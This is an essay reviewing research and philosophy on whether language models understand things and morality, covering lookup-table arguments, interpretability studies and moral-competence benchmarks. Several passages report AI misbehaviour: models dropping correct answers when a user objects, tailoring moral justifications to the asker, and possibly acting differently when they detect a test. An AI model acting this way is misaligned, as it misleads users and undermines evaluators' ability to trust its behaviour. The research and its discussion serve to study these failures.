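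Others think understanding requires experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. Someone might similarly say that no system understands what an eviction letter does to a tenant unless it has felt dread. There is no accepted way to measure experience, in machines or in general, and people often feel they understand something when they don't. Experience might also be needed to acquire some kinds of understanding without being part of them.

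History and experience supplement the first two accounts, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the right combination depends on what a system is for. Ability may be all that matters for a tool that scores applicants, but a tenant who writes to the association at night because she is frightened might reasonably care about more than the system's ability.

### Block's machine

LOOK-UP fails on new inputs because its table is small. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine whose table has no gaps. The setting is a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, sets out how the machine works:

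1. Its programmers list every possible one-hour conversation and keep those in which the machine's side sounds sensible.
2. When the judge types a message A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B.
3. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth line. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

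Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could answer anything the judge might say. He was defending psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Block doesn't require the processing to be like ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed were intelligent just because their psychological mechanisms turned out to be very different from ours. On his view, then, to show that a language model isn't intelligent, one would have to show that it works in a way that couldn't amount to intelligence, as he thinks a lookup table does. Showing that it works differently from a brain wouldn't be enough.

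Nobody could build this machine. McDermott suggests limiting each message to 500 characters. Even if the judge used only letters and spaces, there would be more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible opening messages, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. An impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, but its impossibility matters a lot when we ask what good conversation is evidence of. A real system that gives sensible answers to enough new messages can't store all those answers in a table, so it must have some more compact way of producing them.

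McDermott also disputes the claim that the machine lacks intelligence. He imagines that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and that other software automatically rewrites it, step by step, until it looks up every reply in a table. If the original program was intelligent, it isn't obvious that the rewritten one isn't. We may be misled by looking at the trivial search procedure instead of the whole table. This seems right as far as it goes, but the argument starts with an intelligent program, and Block could say that only the original was intelligent.

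Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it isn't intelligent. A defender of ability-based accounts could point to at least one limit. The table covers only an hour, so the machine cannot reply in the sixty-first minute, whereas a person could carry on.

### Concepts, facts and principles inside a network

If a language model can't be a giant table, it must work some other way. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. They take understanding to be the grasping of connections and distinguish three tiers of it.

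The first tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of a thing to a single internal feature, a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept. These features are hard to find because they overlap, which lets a network store more of them than it has units. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activity from a few patterns at a time, out of a large set. Many of these patterns match concepts that people recognise.

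In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. The feature reached its strongest activity only when the bridge was present, which suggests that it was specific to that bridge rather than to bridges or famous landmarks in general. The model normally answered questions about its physical form by saying it had none. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

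The second tier is understanding the state of the world, in which a model connects features into facts and updates them as things change. The best evidence comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap, so a single move can change many squares. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. Although it never saw a board or the rules, it learned to make legal moves, including in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training. The researchers could work out the contents of every square from the model's internal activity.

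At the third tier, principled understanding, a model finds a rule that unifies many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it was then much like LOOK-UP. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

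The researchers worked out what it had learned. It treats each number as an angle on a circle with 113 steps and adds the angles of the two numbers, a and b. It then scores every possible answer c using

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round the circle. The score is highest for the correct answer. With k = 1, however, 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13. The network therefore combines five values of k, and wrong answers that do well for one value do badly for others. It found this rule only because the training also penalised large weights, which made a compact method cheaper than a long list of memorised sums. A single network had changed from something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION.

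This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce more than a store of memorised answers, but the clearest results come from small networks with very simple tasks. An Othello board has only 64 squares, all visible to both players, and few tenancies are as simple or as transparent. Good predictions also don't guarantee an accurate picture of the world. Chen and colleagues mention a model trained on taxi routes that predicted them well, although its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets.

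### Measuring a feature and altering it

To find out whether a model represents something, researchers often use a probe, a separate small model that predicts a fact from the first model's internal activity. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activity and the weights w and constant b are learned. If the result is positive, the feature is classed as present. Linear probes of Othello-GPT did badly at telling black discs from white ones, but they were almost perfect when Nanda and colleagues used them to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's.

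A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activity, but the model might not use it. A probe might detect from the housing system's activity that an applicant has been in hospital only because the word "hospital" is in her file, and her risk score might be the same without that word. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. Someone with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the climate model's activity, but nobody would say that it understands jet streams.

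Altering a feature is a better test because it shows whether the feature affects what the model does. When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Li uses a story about a crow to explain why this is persuasive. The crow sits outside a window, hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. One of the friends finds seeds on its perch, laid out like the current board. He rearranges them, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, so it's hard to believe that the crow doesn't use the seeds. The housing developer could run a similar test by turning a "hospital" feature up and down and checking whether the risk score changes.

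This evidence has limits too. Setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a state it wouldn't reach by itself, so the bridge experiment shows what the feature can do but is weaker evidence of how much it does in an ordinary conversation. Because features overlap, changing one may also disturb others. Researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model actually uses, since some of what they find may be a statistical artefact. These experiments also concern only a model's structure and abilities, so they won't persuade someone who thinks understanding requires experience.

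### Shortcuts alongside principles

Models often keep their cruder methods when they acquire better ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, ranging from memorised text to general rules. Sometimes the mechanisms work together. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the total at roughly 92 and others calculated the final digit, which together gave 95.

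In other cases, mechanisms within a model compete. Researchers have found one that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if one of the premises is that all vegetations are institutions. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were good enough by then.

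People take shortcuts as well. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many cases. A caseworker with forty files to read on a Friday afternoon may not do that. But a language model can store far more shortcuts than she can, so it can handle many more cases with them before anyone notices.

This makes it hard to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar cases. In familiar ones, a good principle and a shortcut usually give the same answer, so a high test score doesn't show which of them produced it. Suppose the housing system has one mechanism that excuses arrears a tenant couldn't avoid and another that excuses arrears whenever the file mentions a hospital. Both would excuse the rejected applicant. They would give different results for a woman who missed her rent because her bank froze her account by mistake, and for a hospital porter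 who spent his rent money on a holiday. The association could learn a lot by testing the system on cases like these. Even if the developer found the first mechanism inside the model, altered it and confirmed that it worked, the second might still determine the result in some files, and the porter could score higher than the woman.

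## What it takes to understand why something is wrong

Moral performance means producing morally acceptable outputs for whatever reason. A system that excuses the right applicant because her file contains the word "hospital" shows moral performance. Moral competence means producing such outputs because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. When a caseworker keeps making fair decisions, her coworkers reasonably assume that she understands fairness. Freire and colleagues warn against making the same inference about a language model, because its good answers may not come from the understanding and concern that usually produce a person's.

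### Being told why, and understanding why

Suppose the system gives an applicant a bad score largely because of her postcode. A colleague whom a new caseworker trusts tells her that this is unfair because it holds other people's debts against the applicant. The caseworker now knows that the score is unfair, and in a sense she knows why. But if she can't say whether it would also be unfair to count the applicant's own arrears, or those of the applicant's brother, she doesn't understand much about why it is unfair.

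The philosopher Alison Hills describes a similar pair in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her but doesn't know what to conclude about fish, or about animals that farmers treat better. If Mary is right, Hills says, Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Some philosophers also think that relying on someone else's moral judgment makes an act less admirable. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this worry to Kant, who held that we should do our duty because it is our duty, which is not the same as doing what someone told us to.

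According to Hills, understanding why something is wrong involves six abilities. For example, the claim might be "It is unfair to refuse this tenant because of her postcode", and the reason might be that the postcode reflects how her neighbours paid their rent, which she couldn't control.

| Ability | What a caseworker who has it can do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when a colleague says that the postcode reflects the neighbours' debts |
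| Explain it in her own words | Say "You'd be turning her down for what the people next door did" |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | Conclude that a refusal is unfair when told only that it was based on the neighbours' debts |
| Get from the reason to the verdict in a similar case | Conclude that it is also unfair to refuse someone because her brother owes rent |
| Get from the verdict to the reason | Work out that the postcode is the problem when told only that this refusal was unfair |
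| Get from the verdict to the reason in a similar case | Explain that the brother's debts aren't the applicant's when told only that refusing her was unfair |

Hills thinks that each ability is necessary and suspects that together they are enough, provided that the act really is wrong for that reason. If a refusal is fair, nobody can understand why it is unfair, however well they argue that it is.

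The first two abilities are the easiest for a language model to imitate, since it has learned from an enormous number of explanations. The similar cases are a better test if they are really new, because a system that had only memorised the postcode case could not work out the one about the brother.

### Knowing right from wrong without being able to explain it

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) argues that Mary simply knows more than Eleanor and doesn't have a special mental state that Eleanor lacks. Mary knows that farmers may keep animals in crowded stalls, separate them from their young and frighten them on the way to slaughter, while Eleanor knows only that something cruel goes on. After several weeks of conversation, Eleanor might know enough to understand too. A single remark rarely gives people that understanding because what they learn from it depends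 on what they already know. If a doctor says that a friend died of small-cell lung cancer, another doctor can rule out kinds of cancer that a layperson has never heard of.

Sliwa also denies that understanding requires the ability to explain. She imagines Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to the features of a situation that matter. When asked why, Julie may only shrug and say it's just the right thing to do. Sliwa thinks Julie still has deep moral understanding. On this view, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and people can exercise it through perception, emotion, experience or advice as well as through reasoning. A caseworker like Julie might refuse on sight to sign the postcode file, without being able to say much about why.

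This seems right about Julie, who understands more than she can say. Sliwa accepts that a person's ability to explain a moral verdict can be excellent evidence that she understands it. The same ability is weaker evidence in a language model, which learned from millions of other people's explanations and may be able to explain more than it understands.

Sliwa's account also gives experience a larger role. George Orwell described watching a condemned man in Burma step around a puddle on his way to the gallows and seeing at that moment, without reasoning his way to it, how wrong it was to kill him. Sliwa suggests that some of what makes an act wrong, such as what it is like to be the victim, may be fully understood only by people who have gone through something similar. If so, a system without experiences would not fully understand what is wrong with an eviction, though perhaps it would miss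 little of what is wrong with judging someone by her postcode. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral understanding doesn't require experience. None of Hills's six abilities seems to depend on it, and someone could know that pain is bad, and how it affects people, without ever having felt any.

### Grasping what follows from wrongness

Hills's list is about explaining moral verdicts. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that someone could explain them perfectly and still fail to understand something basic. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people need and raise the price. The manager accepts that this would be wrong, and he can explain that he couldn't justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't see this as a reason not to do it. He thinks he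 should do whatever makes the most money, so he raises the price.

Dishaw argues that the manager's thinking is at fault as well as his motives, against the obvious objection that he understands and just doesn't care. Dishaw compares him with a second manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but gives in to temptation. The second manager fails only in motivation, while the first never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price.

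The housing system could fail in the same way. It might write an excellent paragraph on why postcode scoring is unfair and then mark the next applicant down for her postcode. If so, it wouldn't have grasped how the unfairness should affect its decisions. According to Dishaw, a person who grasps this must at least be aware of the relevant fact, regard it as important and be disposed to use it correctly when deciding. The last condition is the easiest to check in a machine.

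Dishaw's account is also less demanding in that it allows someone who reaches the wrong verdict to understand part of a case. He describes Anna, a journalist about to leave for a war zone, who weighs the wrong of lying to her parents against the sleepless nights the truth would cause them. She decides to lie, and Dishaw supposes that this is a mistake. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, but she has correctly identified what matters. A system that gets a hard case wrong may likewise understand part of it, so its verdict alone is a poor measure of its understanding.

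### Failures that newer models have overcome

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that language models lack moral understanding on both Hills's and Sliwa's accounts. The empirical part of the argument relies mostly on experiments from 2023 and 2024, and much of that evidence is now out of date.

For example, models often failed to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling who his mother was. Their accuracy at multiplication collapsed as the numbers got longer. Current models, which usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, can do both. Semler also mentions that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason this way, still struggled with long planning problems. Its successors plan and carry out long software tasks. Models' weakness at chess was never good evidence about their moral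 understanding, since many fair-minded people play chess badly.

Semler took low scores on a set of everyday moral scenarios as evidence that models lacked moral knowledge in Sliwa's sense. That conclusion is also hard to maintain. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when leading models wrote marking guides for analyses of moral cases, they included 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people. It also notes that models' moral judgments still differ from people's in stable ways, as Semler observed. But the abilities Hills describes require the right reason rather than the most common one, so a difference from people isn't necessarily a failure to understand.

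Better reasoning alone doesn't resolve two of Semler's concerns. In a 2023 experiment, models answered difficult questions correctly and then abandoned their answers when a user objected, even if the objection was invalid. A newer model could still do this. The other concern is that developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a moral case is new to a model or closely resembles one in that data.

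### Approval and moral reasons

Semler's other argument is conceptual and doesn't depend on models making mistakes. Post-training uses human rankings, and Semler points out that if the raters had preferred sexist answers, ChatGPT would give sexist answers. So when it refuses to be sexist, it is responding to what people would rate highly, which matches what is right only as long as the raters get it right. She compares it to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because he knows the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet isn't a moral one, and she thinks the same is true of all ChatGPT's reasons.

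Lu (2026) makes a similar argument in *Meta-ethics and AI* about military drones that learn in simulated combat to avoid killing field medics. Lu holds that the training only reinforces a way of earning more reward points and that the drones don't revise any moral framework of their own.

This argument moves too quickly from how a system learned to what it responds to now. ChatGPT would be sexist if its raters had been sexist, but that is a fact about its past. Similarly, the caseworker might see nothing wrong with using postcodes if she had grown up in a town where everyone judged people by their street. It doesn't follow that she objects to them now to please her parents. The man with the joke is different because his good behaviour depends on who is in the room. He would tell the joke if the women left. The comparable question is whether a trained model still answers fairly when nothing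 suggests that a fair answer would please anyone.

Semler considers the comparison with children, who also learn from praise and scolding. She replies that children develop the capacity to reflect critically on moral principles, and that systems trained on patterns and human ratings don't seem able to. This might be true, but it is a claim about what such training can produce, so we would have to examine trained models to find out. It is also unclear that so much reflection is necessary, since Julie acts for moral reasons even though she may be bad at abstract moral reasoning.

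Parental love evolved because it helped spread parents' genes, but parents care about the children themselves. Similarly, selecting for human approval might produce a disposition that isn't about approval. Assuming that the disposition must be about approval is close to the redescription fallacy, with approval in place of prediction. Ratings are also only one influence on a model, along with pretraining and sometimes written norms.

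Still, raters can't separate what is fair from what looks fair to them, so a model may have learned to respond to signs of what people want to hear. Some models abandon correct answers under pressure, which suggests that they have learned this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from 2022 that models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Semler is right that approved answers aren't enough to show that a model responds to moral reasons, but a model trained on people's approval may still be able to do so.

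### What responding to a moral reason would look like

Semler sets out three requirements for responding to moral reasons, which suggest how to test a model. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and be able to change what it does accordingly. A man choosing between two routes home might notice that he would injure a bystander on the quicker one but not treat this as a reason to take the other. Even if he does take the other route, we would want to know whether he would have taken the quicker one if there had been no bystander.

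The staff could test whether the system's verdict depends on winning the manager's approval by giving it four versions of a case. In two, the applicant's low score comes from her postcode, and in the other two it comes from rent she chose not to pay. For each reason, one version comes from a manager who clearly wants the refusal upheld and the other from a manager who wants it overturned. If the verdict depends on the reason for the score and not on what the manager wants, the system is responding to something about the case. If it depends on the manager, the system is much more like the man with the joke.

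The system might also ignore postcodes for a reason unrelated to fairness. Semler gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into people in the same way it avoids furniture. A scoring system might ignore postcodes because they didn't predict anything. The developer could check this with records in which postcodes do predict missed rent. If the system still ignored them, and also ignored the debts of relatives but not the applicant's own, the unfairness of using such information would be a much better explanation.

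It would also have to notice the problem without being asked about it. A model that calls postcode scoring unfair when asked, but does not flag it when drafting a refusal letter that cites the postcode, is responding more to questions about fairness than to unfairness itself.

None of these tests is conclusive. The man might keep the joke to himself in an empty room if he suspected a hidden microphone, and a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A disposition to do whatever thoughtful people would approve of could also match a sense of fairness so closely that no test could tell them apart. But the same is true of well-brought-up people, and we don't usually conclude that they have no moral reasons. If a system passed, we would have good reason to think it had some moral competence, but that wouldn't settle whether it was responsible for what it does.

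### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Many tests of moral understanding ask a model what someone should do, which doesn't show what the model itself will do. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act as those reasons support. He observes that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do it. Either competence can exist without the other. Julie has great practical competence but may have little skill at analysis, while Dishaw's second manager knows what he should do and doesn't do it.

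Lazar, a philosopher who runs experiments on language models, is increasingly confident that the models have analytical competence when they reason about single cases. He suspects that nothing fundamental prevents them from acquiring practical competence too, but acknowledges that his group has mostly studied the analytical kind. He thinks the connection between the two competences depends on coherence, meaning that a model's judgments about different cases make sense together. A model can easily produce a justification for either side of a moral question. If its judgments also have to fit together across many cases, there is more reason to expect its justifications to predict what it does.

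This matters to the applicant because the part of the system that answers her messages may not be the part that scores her, and the two may use different models. If the association's staff ask the chatbot whether it is fair to judge people by their postcodes, they will learn something about how well the chatbot can reason about the question. To find out how the system treats applicants, they would have to alter only the postcodes in a few hundred old files and see whether the scores change.

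## What tests of moral judgment in language models show

The association can check its own system in this way. Most published tests are more general, with researchers putting moral questions to a language model and marking its answers. In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that such tests measure moral performance, and that nobody yet had a good test of moral competence. Their main worry is what they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes it as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath.

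UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university where Haas's co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, describes the tests the group proposes. Models have learned from the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so testers need new cases to catch a model that guesses what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, which few people are likely to have discussed online. Testers should also present each case in several wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Finally, they should vary the details of each case, both those that matter morally and those that don't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. By this standard,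 a competent housing system would treat a month in hospital differently from a month on holiday, but a hospital stay in March the same as one in May.

Moral norms vary between cultures, a difficulty that better test design won't remove. The group suggests that testers may eventually need separate evaluations for different cultures. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

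### Two early tests

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model further trained on five collections of moral questions. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's answers matched liberal Western views, for example by putting autonomy before community. Like human ratings, agreement with people's verdicts is weak evidence that a model understands why something is wrong.

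In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 300 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. The passages in each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs, was or wasn't wrong. Philosophy undergraduates had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The participants, who didn't yet know that a computer was involved, rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair, the participants identified that passage more often than chance would predict, possibly because it was better.

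Aharoni and colleagues picked the best student answers but didn't select among GPT-4's, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. But most of the cases were easy, and the answers only had to sound right to a reader.

### The dispute over MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, marks a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For each of the benchmark's 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote a list of criteria that a good analysis should meet, weighted by importance. A second language model decides whether the first model's analysis meets each one. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey from Lazar's research group, MINT, reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. The survey concludes that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that should support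 them.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Menghang Zhu and Lazar, argues that this conclusion depends on an unequal comparison. The philosophers were asked to list everything that mattered in a case, while the models were asked to write an essay about it, and a good essay leaves things out. No philosophers were asked to write the essays, so we don't know how humans would score. When Zhu and Lazar had three leading models write rubrics for 100 of the cases, the models covered 83–89% of the philosophers' points, the figure mentioned earlier. The same models' essays had scored 68–72%.

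This is a fair objection to the original scores, but the new measure also has a problem. Zhu and Lazar also tested four small models, which would normally reason much less well.

| Model | Share of philosophers' points in its rubrics (%) | Score for its essays (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
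| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The smallest, with about three billion weights, came within a few points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two of the others beat it. Large models scored almost ten points higher than small ones on the essays, but only slightly differently on the rubrics. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify most of what matters in a moral case, and that writing an essay also requires organising it. They may be right, but long lists of sensible points might also overlap whoever writes them, since "considers everyone affected" belongs in the rubric for almost any dilemma. One check would be to mark a model's rubric for one case against the philosophers' rubric for a different one. If the overlap stayed high, the 89% would be poor evidence that the model's rubric reflected anything specific to the case.

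Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow. The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule, a second model reviewed its changes, and together they rewrote 44%. The average essay score then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some rise was to be expected, because more general criteria are usually easier to meet. Some of the narrow wording was a mistake, because philosophers had packed two demands into one criterion. But in a real case the narrow point can be the one that matters. Noticing that a refusal would force an applicant's son to change schools halfway through his exams takes more attention than writing that the refusal will affect her.

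The dispute suggests that the models are better at listing considerations than the original scores implied. It doesn't show that their recommendations follow from those considerations, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a rubric can't test whether they do.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

If a model values something, it should value more of it at least as much. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They took statements describing outcomes and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making ladders of seven statements. A ladder might go from curing a stranger of a mild rash, to curing them of pneumonia, to curing them of a fatal cancer. They discarded the doubtful ladders and kept 100.

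They then had models choose between each rung and an unrelated statement, such as a town getting a new library. They repeated each choice 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of them, and recorded how often the rung won. With 30 unrelated statements for each ladder, every model produced 3,000 curves of seven win rates. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the rungs improve:

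p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model that prefers curing pneumonia to the library, but the library to curing cancer, fails. The coherence score is the share of curves that pass, so a higher score means greater coherence. (Lazar describes it the other way round in his essay, as the share of violations, but the paper's definition and worked examples are clear.)

Scores ranged from 10.1% for a base model, GLM-4.5, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%, though a smaller version of the same model reached 74.3%. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but they often failed to apply that ranking when a third option was added.

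The test is strict, because a single changed choice out of 20 can make a curve fail, and most curves did rise overall. Lazar admits that people are often incoherent too, but he thinks institutions and other people keep this in check.

A less obvious weakness of the score is that a completely flat curve passes, because a win rate that never changes never falls. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend, at 58%. The base model with the lowest score had such a trend in 87% of its curves. A flat curve is sometimes right, since a thousand lives should outweigh every rung of a ladder about a stranger's illness. But some of the high scores may come from models whose choices hardly respond to the rungs, so the score should be read alongside a measure of how much a model responds.

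Among models that reasoned first, an average of 89% of curves passed for ladders about life and species, but only 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions of their training data on subjects where people disagree. Lazar instead suspects, but hasn't yet tested, that post-training gives a model a fairly coherent character on the subjects it covers, and that on other subjects the model falls back on the inconsistent views of its base version. Either explanation would give a landlord reason to doubt a model's consistency about who deserves a scarce flat, because people disagree on that question and few developers would cover it in post-training.

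Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents in three simulated workplaces. In one, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already turned one down because of the cost. The researchers used five prices, with five wordings of the situation at each, and ran every combination 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. This is roughly the pattern expected of a model that responds to the customer's interests.

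But rewording a situation without changing any relevant fact also had large effects. For eight of the nine models, it changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one workplace, and the largest change was 99 points. Averaged over the wordings, most models' behaviour either changed in a consistent direction as the stakes rose or stayed steady. So the stakes often mattered, but the wording could matter more in a particular case. The test covered only three scenarios, each with two possible actions, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Still, the housing system receives an applicant's file in only one wording, so she does not benefit from the system being reasonable on average.

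### Moral ventriloquism

A coherent set of choices would also make it easier to believe a model's explanations. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models often borrow these explanations. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including that of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. They sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at the first two stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the next two to social expectations and rules, and those at the last two to abstract principles such as human rights.

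Models gave answers at the last two stages 86% of the time. The paper puts the figure for human adults at about 20%, with around half at stage 4. The stage of the models' answers also barely changed from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They believe post-training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without any of the development that normally produces mature reasoning.

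The high stages alone are weak evidence for this. A model doesn't have to pass through childhood, so there is no reason to expect its answers to be distributed like people's. The paper also sometimes implies that reaching the same stage on every dilemma means giving the same answer to each, which doesn't follow. A human-rights lawyer might appeal to rights in all six cases and still reason carefully about each. Kasat and colleagues also admit that the result may be circular. Post-training rewards talk of dignity and rights, and Kohlberg's scheme scores such talk highest, so models might score well even without any reasoning behind their words.

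The researchers also compared the models' reasons with the actions they chose. In most models, the two generally matched. But a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave principled justifications for actions that the researchers classed at stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in the large models trained to reason before answering. If a model argues from the sanctity of life and then recommends that Heinz obey the law, its argument may not be what produced its choice. However, Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and someone at any stage could decide either way about Heinz. It is therefore doubtful that a choice alone can be assigned a stage, and the mismatch might partly come from how the researchers classified actions. A better test would use cases in which a stated principle plainly requires one of the options.

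An older study supports the same conclusion without relying on stages. MINT's survey describes a study by Nunes and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about general moral values and then judged concrete cases. The models were consistent within each task, but their general values predicted almost nothing about their judgments of the cases. People's general values predicted their judgments somewhat better. Both models are now out of date, but the design is good because it can reveal when a system endorses fairness in general but doesn't apply it.

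### Moral concepts inside the models

If models only repeated moral phrases, one might expect little moral structure in their internal activity. Researchers have looked for such structure using moral foundations theory, popularized by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The theory divides morality into the basic concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models tasks based on the theory and found that they relied on these concerns differently from a representative sample of people, and that the difference was larger in more capable models. This finding describes the models' answers but does not show what produces them.

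*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues) looked inside 14 models. For each concern, the researchers fed a model short scenarios about it, averaged the resulting activity and subtracted the average for other scenarios. For fairness, this gives

v = mean activity for fairness scenarios − mean activity for the comparison scenarios

The result is a direction in the model's activity. The researchers then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about fairness lay further along this direction than comparison text. In the seven base models, this pattern held for all five concerns. So this structure comes from pretraining, and post-training strengthened it in some models and weakened it in others. The separation was often modest. The researchers' lower limit for AUC, a measure of this separation, was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

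They also altered the activity, much as other researchers did with Othello-GPT's board. They added a multiple of v to a model's activity as it answered a questionnaire about moral values:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity, and α sets the strength and direction of the change. Raising α made the model endorse the concern more, and lowering it had the opposite effect. The shift was close to proportional to α in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Adding the directions also changed answers about personal values and political ideology, in ways that fit what psychologists have found in people.

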